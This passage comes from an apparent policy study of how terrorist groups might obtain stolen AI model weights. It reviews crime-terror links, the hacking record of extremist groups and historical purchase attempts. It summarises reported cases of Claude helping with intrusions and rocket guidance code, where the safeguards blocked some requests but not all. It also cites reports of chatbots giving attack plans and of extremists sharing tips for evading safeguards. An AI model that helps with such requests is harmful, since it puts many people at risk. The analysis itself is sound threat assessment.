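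Police tend to argue instead that criminals and terrorists use the same suppliers. In a speech published as *NCA launches the National Strategic Assessment 2026* (2026), Graeme Biggar, director general of the National Crime Agency, called crime "one ecosystem" and said the money laundering networks the agency breaks up serve criminals, terrorists and hostile states. He was arguing at the time for a new national police service that would include counterterrorism, so he had a reason to stress the connections. The speech doesn't describe any particular launderer who worked for terrorists.

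The critics seem to be mostly right about organisations. Lasting partnerships are rare and depend heavily on local politics. But this research provides little evidence about whether a single supplier would take a terrorist group's money, perhaps unknowingly.

### From guns and drugs to technical services

The cases Phillips and Schiele describe involve ordinary contraband. A faction of Hezbollah apparently bought the explosives for the 1992 bombing of the Israeli embassy in Buenos Aires from Syrian arms traffickers. The 'Ndrangheta, the mafia of Calabria, bought weapons in Eastern Europe and moved them to Islamic State territory in Libya. Other groups got forged documents or were paid to protect smugglers. None of the cases involves a hired hacker. The data also stop in 2005, when there was much less hacking for sale than there is now.

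For hacking services, the 6% for groups outside the drug trade is probably a better starting estimate than the 12%. More than half of the cooperating groups were in the drug trade, and trafficking contacts don't lead naturally to hackers. Even the 6% includes cooperation over weapons and documents, so the share with a lasting partnership in hacking should be lower still. But all of these figures leave out one-off deals, such as a purchase of model weights. They are a reason to doubt that many terrorist groups have hackers they can regularly turn to, but they don't rule out a single purchase.

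A separate study by Perliger and Palmieri, summarised by Phillips and Schiele, looked at pairs of terrorist and criminal groups and found more cooperation when the two shared a religion or came from the same region. This fits the European research, and it suggests that a jihadist group would be less likely to cooperate with its best potential supplier if that is a ransomware gang in another part of the world. However, according to the National Crime Agency's 2026 assessment, online platforms have made it easier for criminals to find specialist services and to outsource work they once did themselves. If hackers sell to anyone who pays, a shared home region should matter less than it did for guns.

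Omelicheva and Markowitz also ask why terrorist groups choose some illegal trades over others. They suggest that groups prefer goods that are easy to move, worth a lot for their weight, and possible to trade without much investment. Drug trafficking fits these criteria well, unlike diamond mining and oil production, which happen in fixed places and take equipment and expertise. They find little evidence that transnational terrorist groups are deeply involved in either of those. Model weights meet only some of the criteria. A stolen copy is valuable and can cross a border in hours, but the original theft takes far more skill than growing poppies. This is another reason to expect terrorists to get involved late in the chain, after someone else has stolen the weights.

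### The Com and 764

The Com, short for The Community, is the most likely candidate for a convergence setting between hackers and violent extremists. The FBI (2025) describes it as a mainly English-speaking collection of online networks with thousands of members, typically aged 11 to 25. It has three main parts. Hacker Com breaks into computers, In Real Life Com arranges physical violence, and Extortion Com mostly exploits children. Members are often active in more than one part, and they maintain relationships in the others in case they need someone's skills. The FBI lists ransomware, cryptocurrency theft and intellectual property theft among their crimes.

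In a separate notice, the FBI adds that members of Hacker Com often sell technical services for profit and that some have links to ransomware groups. It says somebody might start in the violent part, befriend hackers, learn from them and begin hacking too, without leaving their old circle. Others spend their hacking income on taking part in extortion.

These hackers aren't all amateurs. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCA Boss Warns That Teens Are Being “Radicalized” Into Cybercrime Online* reports a significant overlap between The Com and three groups known for stealing data from large companies (Scattered Spider, ShinyHunters and Lapsus$). In its 2025 assessment, quoted in The Record, the National Crime Agency blamed The Com for a growing threat from cybercriminals in Britain and other English-speaking countries. But according to its 2026 assessment, the vast majority of cyberattacks on Britain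 still come from criminals abroad who want money.

The network 764 is a subgroup that grew out of The Com, according to an FBI official quoted in Audacy's *FBI says cybercrime ring called 'The Com' is targeting young people*. Its members befriend vulnerable teenagers, mostly girls, blackmail them into hurting themselves or others on camera, and share the recordings to gain status. The FBI treats this as part of what it calls nihilistic violent extremism. Its director, Patel (2026), defined the term for the US Senate as violence or threats in pursuit of political, social or religious goals that come mainly from hatred of society and a desire to see it collapse.

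The number of cases is growing. The House Oversight Committee (2026) cited 250 FBI investigations connected to 764 as of May 2025. By August 2026 the FBI had more than 450 open cases of nihilistic violent extremism, according to ABC News' *'Most prolific' member of online extremist network 764 sentenced to 77 years* (2026). That category is broader than 764, so the two figures don't measure the network's growth. The FBI said that cases in the wider category had nearly doubled in a year. In Britain, the National Crime Agency recorded six times as many reports of Com networks in 2024 as in 2022, though some of that rise may come from police and technology companies knowing what to look for.

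The court cases are weaker evidence about hacking than the word "terrorism" suggests. Kyle Spitze, a 27-year-old from Tennessee, received the 77-year sentence in August 2026. Prosecutors described his abuse and extortion of girls but mentioned no data theft or larger organisation that gave him orders. In Britain, a court convicted Richard Ehiemere in early 2025 of fraud and of offences involving indecent images of children, which he had committed at 17. The National Crime Agency linked him to a prolific online harm group. His case comes closest to connecting such a group with hacking, but fraud isn't the same as breaking into a company. Cameron Finnigan, who was 19, went to prison for several offences, including assisting suicide and a terrorism offence. The BBC's *'Sadistic' online gangs of teen boys targeting children, says crime agency* mentions an attack guide on his devices, which is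 alarming but doesn't show that he belonged to an organised terrorist group.

The evidence for shared membership is fairly good. The FBI says people in The Com normally move between hacking, violence and extortion, and the British agency also describes membership as loose and fluid. Neither estimates how many people are both capable hackers and violent extremists, and the number could be small. Biggar said in 2026 that the same online spaces turn teenagers into cybercriminals, sexual offenders "or terrorists", but he may mostly have meant that different teenagers become each of these.

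There is much less evidence that anything like a terrorist organisation uses these hackers. None of the three men went to court for hiring a hacker or for hacking for terrorists, and 764, as the FBI describes it, has no treasury to pay for a difficult theft. Paid work for outsiders does exist. Police chiefs from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) said in a statement published by the National Crime Agency that people had tricked or paid children to commit violent crimes for serious criminals or hostile states. They did not name terrorist groups as clients, and the work was violence rather than hacking.

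The Com would also be a risky place for a terrorist group to buy stolen AI. According to the FBI, members who boast about their cryptocurrency often become the next target, and disputes have led to kidnapping and torture. A buyer with a million dollars would be an obvious target. Sellers who brag about their thefts are likely to attract the police.

The greater danger is probably that a hacker would give a stolen model away rather than sell it. A hacker in these networks might pass it to a friend who wants to see society collapse, and the friend would need neither money nor a criminal partner. Or the hacker might post it online to show off. The FBI and the National Crime Agency both name notoriety as one of the main motives in these networks, and a thief who wants to be famous has little reason to keep a stolen frontier model secret.

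## The record of hacking by terrorist groups

The Com includes some capable hackers, but most organisations on governments' terrorist lists have had much weaker ones. The best known of these weaker hackers are supporters of Islamic State (also called ISIS, ISIL or Da'esh), who were most active from 2015 to 2017. Hamas and Hezbollah, which both have Iranian backing, have had more capable hackers. This record may be a poor guide to the next few years, because AI models can now do much of the work that used to require a skilled team.

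### Islamic State's supporters

In January 2015 a group calling itself the Cyber Caliphate took over the Twitter account of US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East. The group also posted military documents to suggest it had broken into the command's own computers, but nearly all of the documents were already public. A month later it apparently took over Newsweek's Twitter account too. *Don't Panic (For Now) About ISIS Hacking* compares the results to digital graffiti.

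The Cyber Caliphate's leader, Junaid Hussain, had gone to prison in Britain for hacking before he joined Islamic State in Syria. In March 2015 he published the names and addresses of about 100 people he took to be US Air Force personnel, as a "kill list" for supporters. He compiled the list without hacking anything. An FBI agent explained that Hussain was very good at searching public sources and had also paid for a commercial records service. Sympathisers had released at least 19 such lists by June 2016, one of them based on data that the hacker Ardit Ferizi had stolen from a US company.

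On 4 April 2016 several of these groups announced that they had merged into the United Cyber Caliphate. The security firm Flashpoint reported that month that the hackers were underfunded, poorly organised and at roughly novice level, according to SecurityWeek's *ISIS Cyber Capabilities Weak, Poorly Organized*. The hackers attacked whichever websites had known weaknesses, and they ran denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site with traffic until it stops working. Flashpoint thought even Hussain had achieved less than one would expect from a former leader of a Western hacking group.

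Flashpoint judged the groups mainly by the attacks they claimed. Kyle Wilhoit, a researcher at the security firm DomainTools, examined their software, which is better evidence because hackers can exaggerate their attacks but can't easily hide bad code. In 2017 he told a security conference that three of the United Cyber Caliphate's attack tools were "garbage", with so many flaws that they were useless, according to IBTimes UK. The group's malware was mostly other people's code with small changes and new bugs. An email system that Islamic State's hackers had built for security leaked information about its users. Wilhoit also found an open server full of propaganda photographs that still contained data on where they were taken.

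Dark Reading's *Hacking the State of the ISIS Cyber Caliphate* adds that the group ran its denial-of-service attacks from supporters' computers rather than the much more powerful networks of infected machines that ordinary criminals use. Wilhoit also found the group testing a kit that criminals use to build malware, but the result was unfinished. By the summer of 2017, Flashpoint had seen no messages from the United Cyber Caliphate since late April.

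### Capability, impact and real ties

Media reports on these hackers often treated a frightening message as evidence of skill, and a flag on a website as evidence that Islamic State had ordered the attack. *Doxing and Defacements* (Alexander and Clifford, 2019), a study published at the US Military Academy at West Point, uses American court cases to separate what the hackers could do, what they achieved and whom they worked for. The table makes the same distinctions for five operations.

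| Operation | What it required | What it achieved | Tie to Islamic State |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malware sent to a Syrian activist group, November 2014 | A deceptive email and custom malware meant to reveal the target's location | Unclear | Possible, but researchers at Citizen Lab couldn't confirm it |
| Takeover of Central Command's accounts, January 2015 | Access to two social media accounts | Embarrassment, with no classified material released | Claimed by the hackers |
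| First kill list, March 2015 | Online research and a paid records service | Fear, and an Ohio man went to prison after reposting it | Hussain was a member, but the official status of his "Hacking Division" is disputed |
| Defacement of British health service websites, February 2017 | Control of some web pages | Graphic war photographs on the pages | Reported in the press, but the Tunisian hackers said they weren't ISIS |
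| Kill list of over 8,000 people, April 2017 | A break-in at a US business's website | A list and a threatening video | The United Cyber Caliphate, from which Islamic State's media had distanced itself |

The hackers who made the most impressive claims often had the weakest ties to Islamic State. In 2015 a group calling itself CyberCaliphate disrupted the French television network TV5Monde. Investigators later connected the attack to a different hacking group, and the French government has since blamed Russian military intelligence. If Islamic State's supporters had carried it out, it would have been by far their most serious attack. Attributing attacks to whoever claims them would therefore overstate terrorists' skill.

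Alexander and Clifford conclude that very few of the people they studied had advanced abilities. Most of the American cases did not even involve a kill list. A woman in Wisconsin broke into Facebook accounts to share propaganda without attracting attention, and members of a propaganda network allegedly broke into accounts because stolen ones stayed open longer than new ones.

One of their cases is more worrying for an AI company because the attacker relied on his access as an employee. John Georgelas, an American who had belonged to a hacking group as a teenager and later joined Islamic State, worked in 2006 as a technician at Rackspace, a company that runs servers for other businesses. He accessed the login details of a client, the pro-Israel lobby group AIPAC, and admitted that he had meant to damage its website. He failed, but the episode cost Rackspace more than $44,000.

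Most studies of terrorist hacking examine whether terrorists could cause physical destruction, such as a power cut, which is a different problem from stealing weights. *Cyber Terrorism* (Evan, Leverett and colleagues, 2017), a Cambridge study for the British insurance industry, divides capability into three stages. "Enabling" activity includes propaganda and encrypted messages, "disruptive" activity includes defacing websites and stealing data, and "destructive" activity causes physical damage. Stealing weights would be disruptive activity of the most advanced kind. Evan and colleagues found that the groups keenest to harm Britain had not shown advanced skills even in disruptive activity.

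### Hamas and Hezbollah

Hamas and Hezbollah have run longer and more patient operations than any of Islamic State's supporters have. According to The Cipher Brief, the CIA concluded in the early 2000s that both groups had the ability and the intention to carry out cyberattacks on American infrastructure. Their best-documented operations since then have been espionage.

In July 2018 the Israeli military announced that Hamas operators had posed as young women online and persuaded soldiers to install spyware disguised as dating and football apps. The operation relied more on deception than on difficult hacking, but it required working spyware and people to run the fake profiles. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas's cyber unit. The strongest evidence on Hezbollah is a 2021 investigation by the Israeli security firm ClearSky, which traced a hacking campaign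 called Lebanese Cedar to Hezbollah's cyber unit and found about 250 breached servers, many of them at telecoms and internet companies. The hackers got in through flaws that were already public.

Each account comes from either the groups' main enemy or a company based in that country, and outsiders can't fully check them. They are still more convincing than a hacker's own boasts, and they describe hackers who wanted to stay hidden.

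State support probably explains part of the difference. Iran has funded and armed Hamas and Hezbollah for decades, and it has capable hackers. In 2022 Microsoft reported that a hacking group based in Lebanon, which it called Polonium, had targeted more than 20 Israeli organisations. Microsoft had moderate confidence that the group coordinated with hackers tied to Iran's intelligence ministry. It didn't identify the group as Hezbollah, so the case shows how Iran could help Hezbollah's hackers but doesn't prove that it did. Hamas and Hezbollah also had territory, salaried staff and the same main enemy for many years, while Islamic State's hackers had a few years in a war zone.

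Even these groups are far from being able to steal model weights. Tricking a soldier into installing an app, or breaking into a server its owner hasn't updated, is at most weak evidence that a group could defeat a company at SL3, RAND's security level for stopping criminal syndicates and insiders. If Hamas or Hezbollah ever got a frontier model by hacking, the skill would more likely come from Iran than from the group itself, and Iran would have its own reasons for wanting the model.

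### Why most groups are so weak

Wilhoit blames recruitment, and told the 2017 conference that Islamic State lacked expertise "in pretty much everything" and that a few better hackers could make it dangerous. This seems right, because people who can break into well-defended networks are rare and can earn good money, legally or illegally, without going to a war zone. However, Flashpoint noted in 2016 that Islamic State had not explicitly tried to recruit sophisticated hackers, so part of the shortage may have come from the group's lack of interest in recruiting them.

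Losing skilled members weakened the group further. American strikes killed Hussain in August 2015 and his successor, Siful Haque Sujan, that December, and another airstrike killed a leader of the United Cyber Caliphate in March 2017. These deaths probably explain why the group became inactive better than they explain why its hacking was never good, since Hussain's output was modest even while he was alive.

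Evan and colleagues put more weight on what terrorists want. The groups that most threatened the West in 2017 wanted mass casualties, and bombs, knives and vehicles were far more likely to cause them than any hacking tool those groups had available. Building a hacking team would have taken years, while Islamic State was losing territory and needed quick results. This explanation fits the record well, but it is less reassuring about AI. A group that sees no point in hacking a power station might still want a stolen model if it thought the model would help it kill people by physical means.

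Hacking also had easier substitutes. A kill list copied from public sources frightened people almost as much as one built from stolen data, and Alexander and Clifford expected sympathisers to keep preferring methods with a high return on a small investment. An open-weight model is the comparable substitute for a stolen frontier model.

Flashpoint's point about funding doesn't apply to every group today. The UN's monitoring team for Islamic State and al-Qaeda cites reports that JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in West Africa, received a single ransom payment of around $50 million (UN Security Council, *Letter dated 3 February 2026 from the President of the Security Council*, 2026). That is far more than the budget RAND assigns to an operation by a criminal syndicate, so JNIM could presumably pay for hackers if it wanted them and could find them.

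Hiring a hacker solves only some of these problems. It makes up for failed recruitment and the deaths of members, but it doesn't help if the leaders would rather spend the money on weapons.

### What could have gone unseen

One objection is that this record includes only hackers who wanted attention or got caught. A group that had quietly stolen something valuable would not publicize it, and investigators might not be able to identify it. For example, GNET's *ISIS's Current Cyber Ambitions* (2026) notes that nobody has officially identified who was responsible for the malware sent to the Syrian activists in 2014, even after an expert investigation.

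The objection is stronger for Hamas and Hezbollah than for Islamic State. Hamas's spyware was useful only while its targets didn't know about it, so there may well be more such operations that remain undisclosed. Islamic State's supporters mostly wanted to look powerful, so they had good reason to announce any better hack they managed. Wilhoit also looked at tools the group had not advertised and found them no better.

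A group that stole a frontier model would want to hide the theft, at least until it had used the model. The public record is good evidence that Islamic State's supporters had little skill up to 2017. It is weaker evidence about a small, disciplined cell, and it can't show what a hired professional did under someone else's name.

### Thirty years of warnings

People have long predicted a sharp rise in terrorist hacking. Evan and colleagues trace warnings of a "digital Pearl Harbor" back to 1990. Heffelfinger's *The Risks Posed by Jihadist Hackers*, an earlier article from West Point, already described jihadist hackers as young and ambitious, with technical skills that lagged well behind their goals. The Strategist, an Australian security publication, credited Islamic State with taking down a major television company and expected the next attack to be more ambitious. If the company was TV5Monde,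 this forecast was based on an attack that Islamic State did not carry out.

Flashpoint expected the United Cyber Caliphate to grow after the merger and keep targeting banks and businesses. About a year later, its analysts found no sign of activity by the group. In 2017 James Clapper, a former US director of national intelligence, told the Senate that the gap between those with the skill to do serious harm and those with the will was closing, according to iHLS's *How Dangerous is ISIS in The Cyber Domain?*. Two years later, Alexander and Clifford found little sign that the gap was closing.

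The Cambridge study contains both kinds of forecast. In the foreword, the chief executive of Pool Re, the insurer that paid for it, wrote that a physically destructive terrorist cyberattack was "only a matter of time". The researchers thought such an attack unlikely before 2020, and none occurred.

Forecasters usually erred by assuming that groups with hostile intentions and internet access would soon learn to hack. Learning was slow, and most groups had more useful work for their people. This is a good reason to discount a new warning based only on intentions or a merger, but a weaker reason to discount one based on a cheap replacement for skill, since lack of skill was a large part of why the earlier forecasts failed.

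### Threat assessments in 2026

Official assessments from 2026 mostly describe the same low level of skill, with more ambition and more use of AI. In February, the UN Security Council's monitoring team reported that Islamic State and al-Qaeda were still trying to build hacking capabilities and were appealing to experts to join them. In August 2025, an established hacker group, the Cyber Jihad Movement, pledged allegiance to Sayf al-Adl, al-Qaeda's de facto leader. The UN team said this could "potentially" increase al-Qaeda's capabilities. The United Cyber Caliphate's 2016 merger looked similar, so a pledge alone is weak evidence of greater capability. The pledge does fit the expectation that terrorist groups gain hackers through sympathy more often than through payment.

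Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) counts 45 terrorist attacks in the EU in 2025 and 486 arrests for terrorist offences. Most attacks and plots involved lone actors or small cells using fairly simple methods. Europol says that terrorists and violent extremists used AI to make propaganda and run chatbots that help with recruitment, and that some shared tips for getting around the models' safeguards. ProtectUK's *Terrorist Cyber Threat Headline Assessment*, which is British police advice for businesses, says terrorists' cyber activity against Britain is probably limited to social media and defacing websites.

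Governments' main worry about hacking remains other governments. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre attributed 75% of cyberattacks on the country's infrastructure to hostile states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. In June 2026 the Five Eyes countries' cybersecurity agencies warned that frontier models could enable cyberattacks within months. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) mentions China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in connection with this warning.

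In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced workable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked. For *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who told her that it had started using AI years earlier. She describes the group using it in combat and everyday operations. So at least one large terrorist organisation uses AI for more than propaganda, which makes it harder to assume that such groups lack the skill to use a capable model.

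### Can AI do the hacking for them?

If a model can break into computer systems, a weak group might no longer need to hire hackers. The best evidence on this is *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It describes people Anthropic caught misusing Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, almost all of whom used models below the company's most capable class.

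| Who | What they did with AI's help |
| --- | --- |
| Russian state-linked spies | Targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole hundreds of gigabytes |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Targeted about 50 organisations and found over a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in one month |
| Criminals linked to ShinyHunters | Took over a terabyte from one technology company, and got from first access to bulk theft within hours at another |
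| Russian-speaking criminal | Attacked about 30 AI companies in four days |
| French-speaking hacktivist, working alone | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, including political and media organisations |
| Cell in northern Yemen | Wrote guidance software for rockets and missiles |

Anthropic describes the hackers in its cases as suspected state groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals. None of the hackers in the table is a known terrorist group. The Yemeni cell comes closest, because the Houthi movement, which the United States lists as a terrorist organisation, controls most of northern Yemen. But Anthropic doesn't attribute the cell to the Houthis, and the cell worked on weapons.

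The cell is still a clear example of AI replacing hired skill. Its members used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the first one's work. They test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of their requests. However, Anthropic says the weapons developers it caught already had the hardware and knew how to work with it, so the AI supplied skills that an existing team lacked.

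The hacktivist, who acted alone and for a political cause, is the closest match to a small terrorist cell that wants to hack. The whole campaign ran on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the hacktivist didn't need to pay for AI. The hacktivist took 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from one platform and built a searchable site that exposed members of a political movement. The site would work as a kill list, and a much better one than any the United Cyber Caliphate made. Anthropic argues that such campaigns would have needed a team of skilled operators a year earlier.

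According to Anthropic, the attacks relied on familiar methods such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices, and people still played a large part in choosing the targets. The Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, but all of them failed, and the criminal never got into Anthropic's own systems. AI help seems to be enough against poorly defended targets, but that is not yet evidence that it would let a weak group reach a frontier model's weights.

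## Case files: terrorists who tried to buy skills, software or weapons material

A hired hacker may leave no trace of the client, so the record of terrorists' own hacking is a poor guide to what they could buy. Their attempts to buy something are better evidence, but courts, official investigators and careful journalists have documented only a few. Some of these involve hacking. The others involve weapons and nuclear material, which resemble stolen model weights because they are rare, valuable and not stocked by ordinary criminals.

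### A thousand dollars for military secrets

In 1998 a man calling himself Khalid Ibrahim contacted young hackers online and offered them money for US military secrets. One of them was Marc Maiffret, a 17-year-old who used the name Chameleon. According to *Hoaxers, Hackers, and Policymakers* (Meinel, 2006), Ibrahim introduced himself as an Indian terrorist living in New Delhi and soon mailed Maiffret $1,000. Days later the FBI raided Maiffret's home, but prosecutors never indicted him.

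In *Testimony before the Special Oversight Panel on Terrorism*, Denning (2000) described what seems to be the same approach. Citing a newspaper report, she told Congress that a member of Harkat-ul-Ansar, a militant group fighting Indian rule in Kashmir, had tried to buy military software from hackers who had stolen it from Pentagon computers. She didn't say that the buyer got it.

It isn't clear that the buyer was a terrorist. Meinel notes that on 11 May 1998, a few days before the contact with Maiffret, the FBI had arrested an Indian immigrant named Khalid Ibrahim for filing a false affidavit on behalf of an al-Qaeda operative. A prosecutor told the press that the two sides were discussing a plea bargain. Meinel infers that Ibrahim was working for the FBI and that the $1,000 was part of an entrapment attempt. The timing is suggestive, but the inference depends on the arrested man and the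 buyer being the same person, and the name is common. The FBI also had a separate reason for the raid, since it suspected Maiffret of defacing an Army website.

O'Reilly's *When Terrorists Come Calling*, a chapter from a book by Kevin Mitnick and William Simon, tells a similar story about two other hackers, "Comrade" and "ne0h", who came to suspect that their break-ins to sensitive systems had served international terrorism. This was their own later guess, and a review in SC Magazine said few of the book's stories were verifiable.

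All that is confirmed is that someone claiming to be a terrorist paid a teenager $1,000 and apparently got nothing secret for it. He may have been a genuine terrorist or an informant, and a hacker who answered his messages had no way to tell which. If he was genuine, he was trying to buy military secrets for the amount RAND now assigns to an amateur's attack.

### Telephone hackers in the Philippines

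In November 2011 Philippine police arrested four people, aged 21 to 31, with help from the FBI. The police accused them of hacking a trunk line of the American telephone company AT&T and diverting $2 million to terrorists, according to GMA News. Dark Reading's *AT&T Hackers Have Terrorism Ties, Police Say* reports that the police said the hackers sent the money directly to a militant cell based in Saudi Arabia, which paid them a commission through Philippine banks.

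One of the four, Paul Kwan, had already been indicted in New Jersey in 2009, accused of breaking into companies' telephone exchanges so that his partners could sell cheap international calls, SC Magazine reported. In this kind of fraud, the partners route their customers' calls through a hacked exchange and keep what the customers pay, while the hacked company is billed for the calls.

The connection to terrorism depends almost entirely on the account of the Philippine police, who said the hackers worked for a group founded by Muhammad Zamir, a Pakistani whom they described as a member of the Southeast Asian militant network Jemaah Islamiyah. SiliconANGLE's *Phone Hackers Arrested for Terrorist Funding Scams* (2011) reports that the FBI refused to give official details and said only that the hackers had targeted AT&T's customers, not the company. According to International Business Times'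 *Manila says arrested hackers funded by Saudi group*, AT&T didn't believe that anyone had breached its customers' accounts. The police's identification of the funders is less convincing because they also said that Jemaah Islamiyah had helped finance the 2008 Mumbai attacks, which Indian and American investigators blame on a different group, Lashkar-e-Taiba.

If the police were right, this was a working partnership that may have lasted for years. Its terms were close to ideal for keeping the partners from cheating each other, because the hackers did the same small job many times and earned a share of each success. But the funders wanted income and didn't ask the hackers to steal any particular thing. A commission on telephone calls also isn't a model for paying someone to spend months attacking a single company.

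### Ardit Ferizi and Islamic State

The best-documented case of a hacker supplying a terrorist group doesn't seem to have involved any payment. Ardit Ferizi, a student from Kosovo who lived in Malaysia, led a group of ethnic Albanian hackers. In April 2015 he wrote to an Islamic State fighter on Twitter, claimed to have data on four million people, and attached screenshots of card and account details from more than 60 of them. The fighter referred him to Junaid Hussain, the British hacker who had published Islamic State's first kill list that March.

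According to court documents summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *ISIL-Linked Kosovo Hacker Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*, Ferizi gained administrator-level access on 13 June 2015 to a server that hosted an American company's website. He searched tens of thousands of customer records for soldiers and government employees, found about 1,300, and gave their details to Hussain the same day. Hussain published the list with a threat on 11 August. Malaysian police arrested Ferizi that September. He pleaded guilty, and an American judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

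Lisa Monaco, formerly President Obama's homeland security adviser, later cited the case as an example of Islamic State "outsourcing" its hacking to a criminal, which is only partly right. Ferizi was certainly a criminal, and he demanded bitcoin from the company when it deleted his files from its server. In a later case, according to The Record, prosecutors alleged that a relative of his in Kosovo had downloaded stolen databases to profit from Ferizi's earlier hacking. But Ferizi approached Islamic State himself, and the Justice Department mentioned no fee in its account. He seems to have given jihadists free access to the kind of data he tried to make money from elsewhere.

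A volunteer like Ferizi solves several of the problems of hiring a hacker. He had no reason to cheat the group, and his screenshots were a free sample. But the group could get only what he could steal, which was the customer list of a poorly defended business. A sympathiser would help a group get model weights only if he already worked at the right company or was one of the few people skilled enough to break into it.

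John Carlin, then the Justice Department's top national security prosecutor, said in 2016 that the case was the first in which officials had seen the threat from combining terrorism and hacking. He was announcing a success and had reason to play up its novelty. Still, his remark suggests that there was no widespread hidden trade between terrorists and hackers at that time, and that officials had little confidence in the Philippine police's claims.

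### Paid hacking that worked

The Sinaloa cartel hired a hacker and got what it wanted. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025), which is mainly about the danger that cameras, phone records and commercial data pose to FBI agents, uses the cartel as an example. In 2018, someone connected to the cartel told an FBI agent that it had hired a hacker who offered "a menu of services" for exploiting phones and other devices, as CyberScoop quotes the audit. The hacker watched people entering and leaving the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out an FBI official, the assistant legal attaché.

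The hacker then used the official's phone number to get a list of calls and the phone's location. Lyngaas reports for CNN that the hacker also used the city's camera system, and that the cartel used the information to kill potential informants. The Star's *Sinaloa cartel used phone data and surveillance cameras to find FBI informants* (2025) reports that the cartel tracked and killed the FBI's sources.

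This account started with one person close to the cartel, and no court has tested it. Neither the hacker's name nor the price is public. But the inspector general was describing a disaster for the FBI, which had no obvious reason to invent it. This case is probably the best evidence that a violent organisation can hire a hacker for something harder than defacing a website.

The cartel was designated a terrorist group at least six years after the hiring, so whether this counts as a terrorist case depends on the date. In 2018 the cartel was a crime group with a huge income, a home city and long practice at corrupting officials. Those advantages would have made it much easier to find a hacker, check the work and punish a cheat. They might also explain some of the hacking, since a hacker with a contact at a telephone company doesn't need to break into its systems.

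Denning told Congress about an older case involving an undoubted terrorist group, the Provisional IRA. She said it had hired hackers to get the home addresses of police and intelligence officers, then used the data to plan a night of killings if the British government didn't meet its terms for a new ceasefire. She gave no names, dates or prices. If the story is accurate, it contradicts the expectation that terrorists rarely buy technical work made to order, but a single unsourced passage in her testimony isn't enough to establish that it happened.

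Ferizi, the cartel's hacker and the IRA's contractors all supplied information about where to find particular people. Shops, telephone companies and local governments all hold such information, so a hacker who fails at one can try another. A frontier model's weights, by contrast, are stored in a few places at most, and their owner knows they are worth stealing.

### Aum Shinrikyo, a rich buyer

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, is the best test of what a wealthy group seeking mass casualties can buy. That October, staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that the cult had assets of around $1 billion and tens of thousands of followers in Japan and Russia. Aum bought chemicals and laboratory equipment through companies it had set up, so suppliers saw an ordinary business customer. It also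 tried to buy laser measuring equipment and molecular-modelling software from American companies.

In Russia, Aum bought a large transport helicopter and obtained an assault rifle to copy, though its factory had produced almost nothing when the police arrived. A notebook belonging to Kiyohide Hayakawa, one of the cult's leaders, contained a question about the cost of a nuclear warhead, followed by several prices. Aum had as much money as any terrorist organisation could reasonably hope for. It bought legal goods easily and some military equipment with effort, but it never got a warhead, the rarest item it sought.

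Aum's use of its own members is more relevant to model weights than its purchases are. In December 1994 some members got into a Mitsubishi Heavy Industries research centre in Hiroshima to take documents about weapons. According to David Kaplan and Andrew Marshall's *The Cult at the End of the World* (1996), an employee who belonged to the cult helped them enter, and they copied restricted files onto laptops. Aum didn't have to bribe the employee or trust a stranger. Stealing model weights this way would be much harder because of their size and the restrictions on copying them, but insiders are a large part of what RAND's SL3 is meant to stop.

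Customers paid Aum's software companies for work that gave the cult access to their data. In March 2000 Tokyo's police announced that the cult had developed their system for tracking 150 police vehicles, some of them unmarked. By then the cult had received secret tracking data on 115 vehicles. According to Denning, it had also written software for at least 80 Japanese firms and 10 government agencies. It usually worked as a subcontractor, so the final customer had almost no chance of knowing who had written the code.

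Denning warned that Aum could have hidden malicious code in this software, but she gave no example. Aum's leader had been in custody since 1995, and by 2000 the companies may have been just a source of income. Still, the case shows that a notorious terrorist group could spend years inside the supply chain of important organisations without breaking in or hiring anyone. AI companies also use contractors, and checking only employees wouldn't have caught Aum.

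Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of the Aum cult for a 2011 study by the Center for a New American Security. They found that Aum's biological weapons programme failed despite ample money and equipment, partly because the leaders gave the work to people they trusted rather than to the best available experts. A group like this might well use its own half-trained programmers to run or steal a model before hiring a skilled outsider.

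### Uranium in Khartoum

Al-Qaeda's attempt to buy uranium went much as the lemons model would predict. Most of what we know comes from Jamal al-Fadl, a former member who testified at a federal trial in New York in February 2001. Around the end of 1993, when al-Qaeda was based in Sudan, his superiors sent him to look into an offer of uranium. The seller was a Sudanese military officer and former government minister, and the price was $1.5 million. Middlemen showed al-Fadl a metal cylinder, perhaps three feet long, with markings mentioning South Africa. He reported back, received $10,000 for his work and handed the deal to others, who were going to have the material tested.

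Al-Fadl never learned for certain how the deal ended. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the 2001 attacks for the US government, concluded in its 2004 report that al-Qaeda had apparently bought the cylinder and then discovered it was bogus. It remains unclear whether al-Qaeda paid the full price.

Al-Fadl is an imperfect witness. He had stolen about $110,000 from al-Qaeda before he went to the Americans, who then supported and protected him. But his account doesn't flatter him, and he didn't claim to know more than a junior go-between would have known. His theft is also an example of the problem with middlemen that Shapiro describes.

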